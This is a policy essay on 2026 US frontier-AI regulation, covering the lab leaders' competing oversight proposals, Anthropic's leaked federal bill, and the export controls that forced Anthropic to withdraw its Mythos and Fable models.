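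By July 2026 the leaders of the three best-known developers all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. They disagreed about who should be in charge:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body under federal supervision, like FINRA, with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory.
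- Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Three months later, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei had publicly called for a much stronger power. Outside evaluators would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

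A company may reasonably draft a weaker bill because it thinks Congress won't pass a stronger one. But Anthropic would also have gained commercially from a single federal rule that made its products hard to block, and legislators who saw only the draft couldn't tell which motive had shaped it.

SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so it doesn't fit the usual fear that incumbents will write rules that burden smaller competitors. Its weakness is that it requires little of large developers. The 2026 proposals for testing and certification could burden smaller competitors, because they would require more of every company they covered. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to cope, while start-ups don't.

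Company practice gave legislators something workable to require, and company lobbying helps explain why they required so little beyond it. CSIS identifies a third influence, the overlap between the experts and advocacy groups who worked on the American rules and those who worked on the European ones. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led one of the groups that drafted the European code.

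### A voluntary framework and a compulsory withdrawal

The Trump administration wanted to replace state AI laws with a light federal standard, but Anthropic's Mythos model led it to consider stricter rules. In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June was much milder. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare.

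On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. According to CSIS, the order barred access by anyone who wasn't a US citizen. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship, and restored them on 1 July.

After that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request alone, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer can still refuse to give early access, but it now knows that the government can take its product off the market.

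The government's treatment of Anthropic therefore affected at least one rival, although it set no legal precedent, since an export order to one company doesn't bind another. Developers may also have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Because the government intervened despite Anthropic's limits on Mythos and safeguards on Fable, a competitor might conclude that consulting officials early protects it better than adding safeguards does.

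Rivals also had reason to wonder whether the order was about the models or about Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The similar limits on OpenAI suggest that officials were worried about what the models could do. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by October companies had begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published criteria, a developer preparing its next release has to guess what the criteria are from what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI.
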